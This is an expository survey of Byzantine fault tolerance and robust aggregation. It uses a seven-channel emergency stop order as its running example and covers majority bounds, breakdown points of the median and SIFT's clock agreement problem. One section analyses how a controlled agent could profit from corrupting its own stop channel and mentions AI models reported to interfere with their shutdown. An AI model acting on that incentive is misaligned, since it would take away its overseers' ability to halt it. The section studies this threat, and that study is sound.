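# Byzantine fault tolerance and robust aggregation when an adversary controls some of the channels

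## One stop order, seven channels, and an adversary

Byzantine fault tolerance is the ability of a computer system to keep giving correct results while some of its parts behave arbitrarily, even in ways that look like deliberate deception. Aircraft flight controls and some blockchains depend on it. Robust aggregation, a related idea from statistics, means combining many reports into one value so that a few false reports cannot pull that value far from the truth. Using a median instead of an average because of a few wild readings is one example. In both fields, the question is how many inputs an adversary can set at will before the output becomes worthless.

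The word "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease. The paper describes generals camped around an enemy city who must agree on a common plan, although they can talk only by messenger and some of them are traitors. The generals stand for processors in a computer, and the traitors for faulty ones.

An operator's order to stop a machine might reach it over seven channels: a hard-wired button, two radio links, a network message and three monitoring programs that watch the operator's console. Each channel delivers a report of either "stop" or "run", and the machine follows the majority. A channel is one path by which a fact reaches the part of the system that acts on it. The aggregator is the rule that turns all the reports into one decision, or the component that runs the rule. If "stop" is coded as 1 and "run" as 0, the majority of the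 seven reports is also their median (the fourth in order of size), so the example belongs to both Byzantine fault tolerance and robust aggregation.

The number of channels is *n*, here seven, and *f* is the largest number of them that the designer assumes to be corrupted. The adversary can make a corrupted channel report anything. The literature calls the other channels honest, which only means that they pass on the operator's order unchanged.

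### Silent channels and false ones

How much damage a faulty channel can do depends on the type of fault. A channel that crashes goes silent permanently, but whatever it delivered before the crash was true. A channel with a Byzantine fault can behave arbitrarily. It may report "run" when the operator said "stop", report nothing, report late, or give two receivers different answers. *The power of the adversary* (Abraham, 2019) places omission faults between the two. In an omission fault, the adversary drops some messages and lets others through, and the affected party does not notice.

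If crashes are the only danger, any report that arrives is correct, so one surviving channel will do and the requirement is just *n* > *f*. Seven channels survive six crashes. Byzantine faults cost more, and for a single receiver the count takes two lines. At most *f* reports are false, so at least *n* − *f* are true. The true reports form the majority whenever *n* − *f* > *f*, that is, whenever

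*n* > 2*f*.

Seven channels therefore tolerate three corrupted ones, because the four true reports form a majority. The receiver need not wait for every channel. In *Replication Management using the State Machine Approach*, Schneider (1990) has it act as soon as it holds *f* + 1 identical answers from different sources. Here that means four matching reports, at least one of which must come from an honest channel.

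No rule can guarantee the right action when the adversary may control half the channels. Suppose that *n* is 2*f*, say six channels of which three may be corrupted. In one case the operator orders "stop" and the adversary makes channels 1 to 3 report "run". In the other the operator orders "run" and the adversary makes channels 4 to 6 report "stop". The machine receives the same six reports both times, so whatever it does is wrong in one of the two cases. Letting the machine query the operator over the same six channels does not solve the problem. *Perfectly Secure Message Transmission Revisited* (Desmedt and Wang, 2018) cites a theorem that, with 2*f* two-way paths, the chance of error is at least ½(1 − 1/*q*), where *q* is the size of the set of numbers from which the messages come. For a two-valued order, that minimum is one in four. With one more path the error can drop to zero, because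 the sender can use all 2*f* + 1 paths and the receiver can take a majority vote.

*Secure Communication in Minimal Connectivity Models* (Franklin and Wright, 2000) states that one sender and one receiver need *f* + 1 separate paths to tolerate *f* crashes and 2*f* + 1 to tolerate *f* Byzantine faults. Real systems have both kinds of fault. Suppose *b* of the *n* channels are Byzantine, *c* others crash, and the machine takes the majority of the reports that arrive. It gets the right answer if *n* − *b* − *c* > *b*, or *n* > 2*b* + *c*. Tolerating one more Byzantine channel therefore takes two extra channels, compared with one for a crash.

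| Byzantine channels among the seven | Crashed channels that the machine can also survive |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 |

The designer also has to decide how the stop machine counts a silent channel. Lamport and his co-authors had their generals default to retreat when no message arrived. If silence counts as "run", an adversary who wants to keep the machine going can cut four wires. If silence counts as "stop", that adversary has to forge reports instead, but anyone who can cut enough wires can halt the machine. Counting silence as "stop" seems right for most stop buttons, though probably not for a ventilator's.

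### What the count takes for granted

The inequality *n* > 2*f* holds only if the channels have several properties that are easy to forget.

Reports must arrive in time. Lamport and colleagues require that a receiver can detect the absence of a message, which in practice means using a time-out. If a message takes at most μ to produce and deliver, and any two clocks differ by at most τ, then a message due at time *T* on the sender's clock arrives by *T* + μ + τ on the receiver's. After that, the receiver can safely treat it as missing. Without a known limit on delay, the receiver can't tell a cut wire from a slow one, and the count changes.

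The honest channels must also agree with one another. Two working processors can get different times from the same clock if they read it while it is advancing. Suppose the operator has just pressed "stop" and *s* honest channels have not caught up. The machine now receives *n* − *f* − *s* true reports and up to *f* + *s* false ones, so it needs *n* > 2(*f* + *s*). With seven channels, three slow ones and one corrupted one are enough to form a majority for "run". If the order remains in force, the error ends once the slow channels catch up, but that delay may still matter for an emergency stop.

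Another condition is that the channels be separate. Desmedt and Wang count only paths that share no intermediate node. If the two radio links in the example run through one receiver board, an adversary who takes over that board controls two votes. The machine must also know which channel each report came from, or one corrupted channel could send seven votes.

The aggregator can also fail. Schneider points out that a single voter can ruin a system full of redundant parts. For results used inside the system, his remedy is to build the voter into whatever uses the result. The voter is then faulty exactly when its user is, and a wrong result does no further harm to a user that is already faulty. That reasoning works well for a database client but badly for a stop order, because the machine itself uses the result, and the operator wants the order to work precisely when the machine is faulty. The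 example must therefore also assume that the vote takes place in hardware the rest of the machine cannot alter.

### Learning a fact and acting alike

So far, one receiver has had to learn one fact. When several receivers must also act alike, the problem is different, but people often confuse the two because both involve votes and false messages.

The machine might have two motor controllers, one for each track, that each read all seven channels and take their own majority. As long as at least four honest channels report the same order, both controllers get it right, even if the corrupted channels send them different reports. But while the order is changing, three of six honest channels may already report "stop" while the other three still report "run". If the seventh channel is corrupted, it can report "stop" to the left controller and "run" to the right one. Each controller then counts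 a four-to-three majority for a different order, and the machine swings round because only its right track is running. Either order would have been defensible at that moment, but both controllers needed to follow the same one. This failure takes only one corrupted channel, even though the limit is three.

Lamport and colleagues define the second problem in terms of a commander who sends an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. Meeting both conditions is harder than taking a majority. Without unforgeable signatures, it requires *n* > 3*f*, where *n* now counts the commander and lieutenants rather than the channels into one receiver. Wiring every receiver to the same source does not remove this requirement, because a failing component can put a marginal voltage on the line that some receivers read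 as 0 and others as 1.

Solving either problem leaves the other open. Agreement among the controllers guarantees that they all use the same input, but that input may be wrong. The remedy in the 1982 paper is to use several separate input devices for anything important, such as redundant radars in a missile defence system. Redundant radars are still not enough if the computers behind them work from different data. A stop system with one receiver needs only a solution to the learning problem. One with several independent actuators needs solutions to both, so *n* > 2*f* is the wrong bound for it.

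### What an adversary model must specify

"Three corrupted channels" is not yet a full description of a threat. An adversary model has to settle four things.

- How many channels the adversary may corrupt. The usual answer is a fixed threshold *f*. Decentralized Thoughts' *The threshold adversary* (2019), a post on a blog about distributed computing, lists the common ones as fewer than *n*, fewer than *n*/2 and fewer than *n*/3.
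- Which channels. A threshold normally allows any set of up to *f*, so a proof has to cover the worst set. There are usually exemptions, though. In Franklin and Wright's model the adversary can take any relay between sender and receiver but neither the sender nor the receiver.
- When it chooses. A static adversary picks its channels before the system starts, while an adaptive one picks during the run, in the light of what it has learned. A mobile one can also let go of a channel and take another.
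- What it knows when it chooses. Franklin and Wright let theirs know the whole protocol and every input except the message itself and the random choices of the honest parties. Statisticians draw a similar line: Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, describe an adversary by the corruptions it can make and by whether it knows the contents of the sample when it makes them.

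Abraham adds computing power to the list, which matters mainly where a defence relies on cryptography.

For the plain vote of seven, only the number of corrupted channels matters. As long as no more than three are corrupted in any one vote, four true reports remain, regardless of which channels are corrupted or what the adversary knows. Abraham points out that, in general, having to choose in advance does not weaken the adversary when a protocol is deterministic, because it can predict the whole run.

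The adversary's timing and knowledge start to matter once the designer uses randomness to save effort. Suppose the machine reads three of its seven channels each time, drawn at random, and the adversary can corrupt two. If the adversary must choose before the draw, both corrupted channels are among the three in 5 of the 35 possible draws, so it wins one vote in seven on average. If it can see the draw first, it can use its two corruptions on channels that were drawn and win every vote.

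### Why the machine might be the adversary

In most of this work the adversary is a broken part or an outside attacker. With a stop order, it may instead be the machine being stopped, here called the controlled agent. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) models an agent that acts, after which its programmers either press a shutdown button or do not, and the agent acts again. The agent values running at *v* and being shut down at *c*. A first action, such as corrupting a stop channel, might lower the value of running by χ but raise the chance that nobody presses the button from *p* to *p* + δ. The agent gains from that action whenever δ(*v* − χ − *c*) > *p*χ. For example, suppose running is worth 100, shutdown is worth 0, and the chance of a press is 50%. An action that lowers the value of running by 1 and the chance of a press to 40% raises the agent's expected value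 from 50 to 59.4. This incentive doesn't require malice or a wish to survive, only that the agent gets more by running than by stopping. If *c* is high enough the incentive reverses, and the agent described in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), whose goal is to be shut down, would push its own off-button. An agent still learning what people value may also have reason to obey, because a stop order is evidence about which actions are good. But *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that programmer errors in the agent's model of rewards can remove that reason. A controlled agent could therefore have a motive to corrupt a stop channel, depending on what it gains by running, and experimenters have since reported AI models that interfered with their own shutdown.

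This matters for the bounds because of how *f* is chosen. Schneider notes that engineers typically choose it from statistics on component reliability, and he relies on physical and electrical isolation to make failures independent. Under those assumptions, allowing for three failures is generous. If each channel fails on one day in a hundred, independently of the rest, four or more of the seven fail on the same day about once in three million days. That figure doesn't apply to an adversary that picks its targets, because the fourth channel fails whenever the adversary chooses to attack it. Decentralized Thoughts concedes that very little can be done against an adversary of unlimited power, and so every model assumes a limit, either on the number of parties the adversary controls or on its share of a scarce resource such as computing power or coins. Every bound in the field therefore assumes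 that at most *f* are corrupted, which leaves open what happens when the controlled agent sets *f*.

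## 1964 to 1992: How much false data a median can take

A stop order has only two values, so there is only one way to misreport it. Many channels instead carry a number, such as a temperature, a speed or a distance, and a false number can be wrong by any amount. Statisticians face the same problem when a decimal point is misplaced or an instrument breaks. They usually ask what fraction of the data can be false, whereas researchers in distributed computing ask how many parties can be faulty. Here *n* is the number of readings, one from each channel.

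### The contamination model and the breakdown point

John Tukey, a statistician at Princeton, was apparently the first to recognise how strongly some standard methods react to small departures from their assumptions, as Huber recalls in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics* (2002). In his 1960 paper on the subject, Tukey warned that departures an analyst would barely notice may still have large effects.

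Peter Huber turned this concern into a model in 1964. Most readings follow a bell curve around the true value, but each has a small probability ε of coming from some other, unknown distribution:

*F* = (1 − ε)Φ + ε*H*.

Here Φ is the bell curve, *H* is the contamination, and *F* is the distribution the analyst samples from. If ε is 1% and *H* is centred 1,000 units from the truth, the mean of *F* is off by 10. Since *H* can lie anywhere, the mean can be off by any amount, however small ε is. Huber's estimators compromise between the mean and the median. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, calls the work the founding paper of a "stability theory of statistical procedures".

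Contamination in this model is still random. With seven readings and ε at 10%, four or more are bad in about one sample in 370, and the bad values don't depend on the good ones. An adversary can make four or more bad readings more likely and choose their values based on the good ones.

Frank Hampel asked in his 1968 doctoral thesis how much contamination an estimate could take. He had worked out how far an estimate moves when a tiny share of the data changes, which is like finding the slope of a curve at one point. A slope is a good guide only near that point, so he also wanted to know how far the data could change before the estimate went off to infinity. He named this distance the breakdown point and published the concept in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (Hampel, 1971). In a comment published with *Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005), he credits a 1967 idea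 of J. L. Hodges as an inspiration. His rule of thumb there is that the slope predicts the error very accurately up to about a quarter of the breakdown point and remains usable slightly beyond half of it.

Hampel's definition concerns very large samples, and it uses a measure of distance (the Prokhorov distance) that covers small rounding errors in many readings as well as huge errors in a few. In 1983 David Donoho and Huber gave a simpler version that involves no probability at all. Take a sample *x* of *n* readings and an estimator *T*, and let an adversary replace any *k* readings with any values it likes. The breakdown point is the smallest fraction *k*/*n* that lets the adversary move the estimate without limit:

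ε\*(*T*, *x*) = (1/*n*) · min { *k* : sup |*T*(*x*) − *T*(*y*)| = ∞ },

where *y* ranges over all samples that differ from *x* in at most *k* readings. Because the definition considers every possible replacement, it covers an adversary that has seen all the honest readings first.

Some authors, such as Loh (2023) in the lecture slides *Robust statistics*, define the breakdown point as the largest fraction of readings that can be replaced without breaking the estimate. This is always one reading less than under Donoho and Huber's definition, so the mean has a breakdown point of 0 instead of 1/*n*, and the median of seven readings has 3/7 instead of 4/7. The values below use Donoho and Huber's definition.

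### Mean, trimmed mean and median

Adding *t* to one of *n* readings adds *t*/*n* to their mean. An adversary can make *t* as large as it likes, so a single false reading can move the mean by any amount, and the mean's breakdown point is 1/*n*.

The trimmed mean drops the *g* lowest and the *g* highest readings and averages the rest. If the adversary replaces at most *g* readings, at most *g* lie above the highest honest reading and at most *g* lie below the lowest, so trimming removes all of these. The remaining readings lie within the honest range, and so does their average. If the adversary makes *g* + 1 readings enormous, trimming removes only *g* of them, and the one left can make the average arbitrarily large. The trimmed mean's breakdown point is therefore (*g* + 1)/*n*.

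The median is the trimmed mean with as much trimming as possible. When *n* is odd, *g* is (*n* − 1)/2 and one reading is left. When *n* is even, *g* is *n*/2 − 1 and the median is the average of the two that are left. Both cases give a breakdown point of

⌊(*n* + 1)/2⌋ / *n*,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, note that this value is the same for every sample. The median thus survives ⌊(*n* − 1)/2⌋ false readings, which is the largest *f* with *n* > 2*f*, the same limit as for the majority vote.

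Suppose seven thermometers report 98, 99, 100, 100, 101, 102 and 103. An adversary who wants to raise the median should replace the lowest readings, because each replacement moves a reading from below the median to above it. The table shows the effect of replacing them one by one with 1,000.

| Lowest readings replaced by 1,000 | Mean | Trimmed mean (one dropped at each end) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
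| 0 | 100.4 | 100.4 | 100 |
| 1 | 229.3 | 101.2 | 101 |
| 2 | 358.0 | 281.2 | 102 |
| 3 | 486.6 | 461.2 | 103 |
| 4 | 615.1 | 641.0 | 1,000 |

One false reading ruins the mean. Three can raise the median only to 103, or lower it only to 98 if the adversary replaces the highest readings with very low ones. A fourth can put the median anywhere, and it is then further from the truth than the mean is. Hannu Oja, another of the commentators on Davies and Gather, gives the general rule that if *n* = 2*k* − 1 and *s* readings are false, the median stays between the (*k* − *s*)th and the (*k* + *s*)th of the original readings, ordered by size. That range is narrow here only because the honest thermometers' readings are close together. When they aren't, a corrupted minority can move the median a long way.

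Another obvious defence is to throw out suspicious readings and average the rest. Loh points out that outliers can be hard to recognise without a robust estimate to compare them with, and that several outliers may mask one another. In the thermometer example, suppose the rule is to drop any reading more than two standard deviations from the mean. A single reading of 1,000 is about 2.3 standard deviations away, so the rule drops it. Two readings of 1,000 raise the mean and the standard deviation so much that each is only about 1.5 standard deviations away. The rule keeps both, and the average is 358.

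Measuring suspicion against the median works better but can fail when many readings are identical. The usual measure of spread is the median absolute deviation, the median of the readings' distances from their median. Davies and Gather give a sample of eleven readings in which five are exactly 1.3. Changing one other reading to 1.3 makes six of the eleven identical, so the median absolute deviation falls to zero. They count this as breakdown, which makes the breakdown point 1/11, compared with 5/11 for a sample without repeated values. A filter that drops everything more than three such deviations from the median would then discard every honest reading except the 1.3s. Coarsely rounded sensors often produce repeated values.

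### Why the limit is one half

An estimator is translation equivariant if adding the same amount to every reading adds that amount to the answer. This is a natural property to want in a thermometer system, since converting from Celsius to kelvin should add 273.15 to the result and change nothing else. The mean, the trimmed mean and the median all have it. Davies and Gather proved a general theorem which implies that no translation equivariant estimator has a higher breakdown point than the median.

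The proof compares two altered samples. Sample A raises the four highest thermometers by 1,000, and sample B lowers the other three by 1,000.

- A: 98, 99, 100, 1100, 1101, 1102, 1103
- B: −902, −901, −900, 100, 101, 102, 103

Each reading in A is exactly 1,000 above the matching reading in B, so the answer for A must be 1,000 above the answer for B. At least one of the two answers is then 500 or more away from the answer for the original sample. If the difference is *c* instead of 1,000, at least one answer is *c*/2 or more away, and *c* can be as large as the adversary likes. The adversary replaced four readings to make A and three to make B, so four replacements are always enough to break the estimator. The median gives 1,100 for A and 100 for B, so it fails only when the adversary has replaced four readings.

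This is close to the earlier argument about six stop channels, half of them corrupted. An aggregator that receives sample A can't determine whether four thermometers read 1,000 too high or three read 1,000 too low.

Davies and Gather themselves doubt that the theorem fully explains the median's behaviour. In the six readings 1.5, 1.8, 1.3, 1.5 + λ, 1.8 + λ and 1.3 + λ, where λ is huge, the last three are the first three shifted by λ. Every estimator that shifts with the data must break down on some sample of this kind. But if the fourth reading is 1.51 + λ instead, the two halves no longer match exactly, and it is easy to define an estimator that shifts with the data and doesn't break down on that sample. The median breaks down on both samples. Peter Rousseeuw replied in the published discussion that breakdown is a worst-case concept, so the first sample is enough. Rousseeuw seems right when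 there is an adversary, because an adversary who can see the honest readings can copy their spacing.

Without the shifting condition, the theorem fails. An estimator that always returns 100 has a breakdown point of 1, since false data cannot change its output. So does a mean clipped to the range from −*n* to *n*. Xuming He, also writing in the discussion, calls this second estimator mathematically legitimate but contrary to the spirit of the concept. Real sensors do have limits, though, and Davies and Gather accept that prior knowledge of the possible range can justify dropping the condition. If the seven thermometers can only report values from 0 to 200, one false reading can shift their mean by at most 200/7, or about 29 degrees. The mean never formally breaks down, but a 29-degree error may be enough to wreck whatever the thermometers control.

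Hampel objected that his original definition has nothing to do with shifting, which he regards as a convenience that makes the theorems neater. Marc Genton and André Lucas proposed changing the test so that an estimate counts as broken down when it no longer carries useful information about the honest data, whether or not it has gone to infinity. The confined mean fails that test after one large enough false reading, because it is then at the edge of its range whatever the other readings are.

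### When the reports are yes or no

For yes/no reports, some such change is unavoidable. The majority vote on a stop order is a median of 0s and 1s, so it can never be off by more than 1. Under the 1983 definition, it therefore can't break down, even if the adversary controls all seven channels. Davies and Gather similarly mention that an estimate of a proportion from yes/no data can have a breakdown point of 1.

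The number of false reports needed to reverse the decision is a more useful count, and it depends on how divided the honest reports are. If all seven channels would honestly report "stop", the adversary must change four reports. If the honest reports would split six to one, it must change three, and if they would split four to three, it must change only one. In general, when *n* is odd and *h* honest reports form the majority, the adversary must change *h* − (*n* − 1)/2 of those *h* reports.

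Honest reports can be divided by slow channels, and also by a true value close to the decision limit. Suppose each thermometer votes "stop" when it reads above 150. All seven honest votes are "run", and the adversary needs four lies to reverse the result. If the limit is 100.5 instead, the honest votes are four for "run" and three for "stop", and one lie is enough. Taking the median of the temperatures and comparing it with the limit gives no extra protection, because one false reading moves the median from 100 to 101, past the limit.

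Oja's definition of breakdown applies to both votes and temperatures. An estimator breaks down with *s* false reports if the set of answers the adversary can produce no longer depends on the honest data. With three false reports among seven votes, that set still depends on the four honest votes, because the adversary can get either answer if they are split but cannot change the result if all four are "stop". With four false reports, the adversary can always get either answer. The vote's breakdown point is therefore 4/7, the same as the median's, but with three false reports the right decision is guaranteed only when the honest channels are unanimous.

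### Reports with several coordinates

A channel may also report several numbers, such as a position with *d* coordinates. The simplest aggregator takes the median of each coordinate separately, which keeps the breakdown point at about 1/2. The result depends on the choice of axes, though, and can be far from every report. If three honest channels report (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the separate medians give (0, 0, 0), which lies outside the triangle formed by the reports.

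Another aggregator picks the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. It also has a breakdown point of 1/2. Rotating the axes doesn't affect it, but measuring one coordinate in feet instead of metres does. Statisticians have therefore often asked for affine equivariance, which requires the answer to change in step with any shift, rotation, stretching or skewing of the coordinates.

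Meeting that requirement can greatly reduce the share of false data an estimator tolerates. In *Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness*, Donoho and Gasko (1992) studied a generalised median that meets it. In the plane, a point's depth is the smallest number of reports on either side of any line through it, including reports on the line itself. The deepest point takes the place of the median. In space, planes replace the lines. They showed that this estimator has a breakdown point of at least 1/(*d* + 1), where *d* is the number of coordinates, rising to as much as 1/3 when the data are symmetric. Several methods that reject apparent outliers and average the rest have breakdown points no higher than 1/(*d* + 1), which is slightly less than 1% with a hundred coordinates.

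Davies and Gather use a triangle to show why the loss can be unavoidable. Three reports lie at (0, 1), (0, −1) and (√3, 0), the corners of an equilateral triangle. By symmetry, any affine equivariant estimator must return the centre, (1/√3, 0). If an adversary moves the third report to (η√3, 0), this stretches the triangle by a factor η in one direction, so the estimate must become (η/√3, 0). One false report in three can therefore send the estimate to infinity as η grows. The same argument in *d* dimensions, with reports at the corners of a regular simplex (the higher-dimensional version of the triangle), shows that one false report in *d* + 1 is enough.

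The triangle is a special case. Davies and Gather also constructed an affine equivariant estimator whose breakdown point reaches 1/2 on some samples, including large enough samples from a bell-shaped distribution. Hampel advised giving up exact equivariance, partly because large errors often affect one coordinate at a time. This seems sensible for sensors that report in fixed units along fixed axes, and it lets the designer use a separate median for each coordinate.

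### What a high breakdown point costs

In one dimension, the plain median is not the only estimator with a breakdown point of 1/2. In large clean samples with normally distributed errors, the median needs about 157 readings for every 100 the mean needs to reach the same precision. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, examined a family of estimators that includes compromises between the two. In one of these, each reading pulls the estimate towards itself with a force equal to its distance from the estimate, up to a fixed cap, and the estimate settles where the pulls cancel. A very small cap gives the median, and a very large one gives the mean.

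The breakdown point is 1/2 for any cap. If the estimate moved far above all the honest readings, each of them would pull it back with the full force of the cap, and a corrupted minority could not pull as hard the other way. With a cap of 2, the seven thermometers give an estimate of 100.4. Replacing the lowest one, two or three readings with 1,000 raises it to 101.2, 102 or 103.5 respectively, and replacing a fourth raises it to 998.5. This estimator makes better use of clean data than the median, but three false readings can push it slightly beyond the range of the honest readings.

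The question is harder in regression, where analysts fit a line or a surface to the data. Huber later thought that some people had exaggerated the importance of high breakdown points there, and he partly blamed his own paper with Donoho. Huber called uncritical insistence on a breakdown point near 50% just as foolish as uncritical use of a method with one below 5%. In the 2005 discussion, Xuming He likewise saw little reason, in most cases, to aim for the highest possible breakdown point, since an analyst must weigh it against other qualities.

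Both were writing about data analysis, where large errors are mostly accidents and an analyst may have a fair idea how common they are. A designer who faces an adversary has a better reason to want the full 50%, because the adversary decides how many readings are false. But the breakdown point is only the fraction of false readings at which the error becomes unlimited. A median of seven channels with three corrupted is still below that point, yet it can be as far off as the most extreme honest reading.

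## 1978 to 1982: Why agreement needs more than three times as many parties as traitors

Taking the median of three readings protects a computer against one false reading, but two computers that do this are guaranteed to get the same answer only if they work from the same three readings. Engineers at SRI International, a research institute in California, ran into this problem in the 1970s while designing SIFT (Software Implemented Fault Tolerance), an experimental flight computer for NASA. *SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport and colleagues, 1978) explains that NASA wanted airliners that would save fuel by flying with much less natural stability, so that safety would depend on the computers working throughout the flight. *Development and Analysis of the Software Implemented Fault-Tolerance (SIFT) Computer* (Goldberg, Green and colleagues, 1984) gives the target as less than one chance in a billion of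 failure during a ten-hour flight. SRI expected a single processor to fail about once in 10,000 hours, which is one chance in a thousand for the same flight.

SIFT therefore had several ordinary computers run each critical task. Any computer that needed the result read all the copies and usually took a two-out-of-three vote. For this to work, the computers' clocks had to stay within about 50 microseconds of one another. The traditional method used three clocks, each of which regularly reset itself to the median of its own time and the times it received from the other two.

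Suppose clock A is 20 microseconds ahead of clock B, and clock C is faulty. A reads C as 10 microseconds ahead of A, while B reads C as 10 microseconds behind B. This can happen if C sends out a badly degraded pulse, because slightly different detectors may register it at different moments. A and B each take the median of the three times, which is their own, so neither adjusts and they keep drifting apart until the system fails. Both medians lie within the range of the honest clocks, as the median's breakdown point guarantees, but they differ because A and B read C differently.

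Wensley and colleagues did not expect faulty clocks to be malicious. But they reasoned that, with such a strict target, they could ignore a kind of failure only if they could show that it was sufficiently improbable, and nobody could show that for a clock that misleads its neighbours in exactly the wrong way. They therefore assumed the worst about how a faulty part of SIFT would behave, but treated the number of faulty parts statistically, assuming in their reliability calculation that hardware faults occur independently and at a constant rate.

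The same difficulty arose when the computers had to share a sensor reading or agree on which of them had failed. Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) admit in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* that the project had "naively assumed" that simple majority votes would be enough. Lamport later described each person's contribution in a note on the paper. Colleagues at SRI had formulated the problem before he arrived. Robert Shostak solved it for four computers and proved it unsolvable with too few, Marshall Pease extended the solution to any number of faults, and Lamport added a version with signatures.

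*The Byzantine Generals Problem* introduced the generals two years later, in 1982. Lamport had noticed that another computing puzzle, the dining philosophers problem, received a lot of attention because of its story, and he writes in a note on the 1982 paper that its main purpose was to give the agreement problem its new name. He originally made the generals Albanian, but changed this after his colleague Jack Goldberg pointed out that Albanians outside Albania might object.

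### The two conditions

In the 1980 version, each of *n* processors has a private value, such as a clock reading, and must build a list with one entry per processor. The honest processors must all end up with the same list. The entry for each honest processor must be that processor's private value, while the entry for a faulty processor can be anything. The honest processors can then apply the same rule to the list, such as taking the median, and get the same answer.

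The 1982 paper deals with one entry at a time. A commander sends an order to *n* − 1 lieutenants, and the procedure must meet two conditions:

- **IC1:** All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- **IC2:** If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sends.

IC stands for interactive consistency. When the commander is loyal, IC1 follows from IC2, so IC1 adds a requirement only when he is a traitor. Either condition is easy to meet alone. Lieutenants who always retreat satisfy IC1, and lieutenants who always obey the commander satisfy IC2. To build the full list, the generals run the procedure *n* times, with a different general as commander each time.

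### Three generals and one traitor

In the 1982 paper, the generals send "oral messages," whose content is entirely up to the sender. A lieutenant can therefore lie about what the commander told him, but unforgeable signatures would prevent this.

Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack" from the commander, and Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander said "retreat". Lieutenant 1 knows there may be a traitor, but not who it is. The table shows three ways these messages could arise.

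| Traitor | Commander tells Lieutenant 1 | Commander tells Lieutenant 2 | Lieutenant 1 tells Lieutenant 2 that he heard | Lieutenant 2 tells Lieutenant 1 that he heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 2 | attack | attack | attack | retreat |
| Commander | attack | retreat | attack | retreat |
| Lieutenant 1 | retreat | retreat | attack | retreat |

If Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, the commander is loyal and has ordered an attack, so IC2 requires Lieutenant 1 to attack. But Lieutenant 1 hears the same messages when the commander is the traitor. He can't tell the two situations apart, so he must attack in both.

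Lieutenant 2 has the same difficulty. If Lieutenant 1 is the traitor, IC2 requires Lieutenant 2 to retreat. He hears the same messages when the commander is the traitor, so he must retreat then as well. Any rule that satisfies IC2 therefore makes Lieutenant 1 attack and Lieutenant 2 retreat when the commander is the traitor, which violates IC1.

More rounds of messages don't help. If Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, he can work out everything a loyal Lieutenant 2 would say after receiving "retreat", including what the commander would have told him in later rounds, and then say exactly that. A traitorous commander can likewise act throughout as if he had given one order when dealing with Lieutenant 1 and a different order when dealing with Lieutenant 2. The proof by Pease and colleagues allows any number of rounds. It constructs three complete histories, one for each row of the table, and shows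 that neither lieutenant can distinguish the two in which he is loyal.

Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be very suspicious of the informal version of this argument, even though its conclusion is correct. They had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results, and they knew of no area of computer science or mathematics where informal reasoning was more likely to go wrong. They refer readers to the 1980 paper for a rigorous proof.

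The stop machine with two motor controllers has the same problem. One channel and the two controllers that read it make three parties. If any of the three may be faulty, the controllers cannot agree on what the channel reported by exchanging the values they received, because each must allow for a fault in the other controller as well as in the channel. If both controllers were known to be sound, the exchange would be enough, because each would learn what the other had received and both could apply the same fixed rule.

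### From three generals to 3*f*

A larger group with the same proportion of traitors, such as six generals with two traitors among them, does no better. The 1982 paper shows this by having three generals each simulate two of the six.

Suppose someone had a procedure that let six generals cope with two traitors. Three other generals could then use it by playing the six among themselves. The commander of the three plays the commander of the six and one of the lieutenants, and each of his two lieutenants plays two of the remaining four. They send one another all the messages that the six would send. If one of the three is a traitor, he controls two of the six characters, which the procedure can cope with by assumption. The lieutenants played by loyal generals therefore all arrive at the same order, and it is the one the commander gave if he is loyal. Each real lieutenant obeys the order that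 his two characters arrived at.

The three generals would then have coped with one traitor, which is impossible, so the procedure for six cannot exist. The same argument rules out every group of 3*f* or fewer generals with *f* traitors (except a group of two, which has nothing to agree on), because three players can always divide the parts so that nobody plays more than *f*. The argument fails for seven generals with two traitors because one player must take at least three parts, and if he is the traitor, the procedure faces more traitors than the two it can tolerate.

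### Approximate agreement is no easier

Clocks don't need to agree exactly, which raises the question of whether a looser requirement avoids the problem. Pease and colleagues left approximate agreement for later work, and the 1982 paper took it up with a version in which the commander orders a time of attack. All loyal lieutenants must attack within ten minutes of one another and, if the commander is loyal, within ten minutes of the time he gave.

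If three generals could do this despite one traitor, they could use the same procedure to send an order, with 1:00 meaning "attack" and 2:00 meaning "retreat". A lieutenant who ends up with 1:10 or earlier attacks, and one who ends up with 1:50 or later retreats. A lieutenant with a time in between asks the other lieutenant for his decision and follows it, or retreats if the other is also undecided.

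If the commander is loyal, a loyal lieutenant's time is within ten minutes of the one the commander sent, so the lieutenant gets the right order at once. If the commander is the traitor, both lieutenants are loyal and their times differ by at most ten minutes. One of them can't have 1:10 or earlier while the other has 1:50 or later, so they end up doing the same thing. The three generals would then have solved the original problem, which is impossible. A looser tolerance doesn't help, because the commander can choose two times that are further apart. As before, the result extends to 3*f* generals by having each of the three act out the parts of *f* generals.

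So no way of combining the readings can keep SIFT's three clocks synchronised if one is faulty. Wensley and colleagues had already announced this result in 1978 but thought their proof too complex to print. In *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems*, Fischer, Lynch and Merritt (1986) later proved that clock synchronisation and several related problems require more than 3*f* parties.

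Engineers were slow to learn this. Goldberg and colleagues wrote in 1984 that many designers of fault-tolerant computers apparently didn't know that three clocks are too few without digital signatures. Lamport says a former Boeing employee told him in 1997 that the company's passenger-aircraft designers learned of the problem in 1986 and took it into account, but that its military-aircraft and space-station groups still didn't understand it in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

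### Four generals, worked by hand

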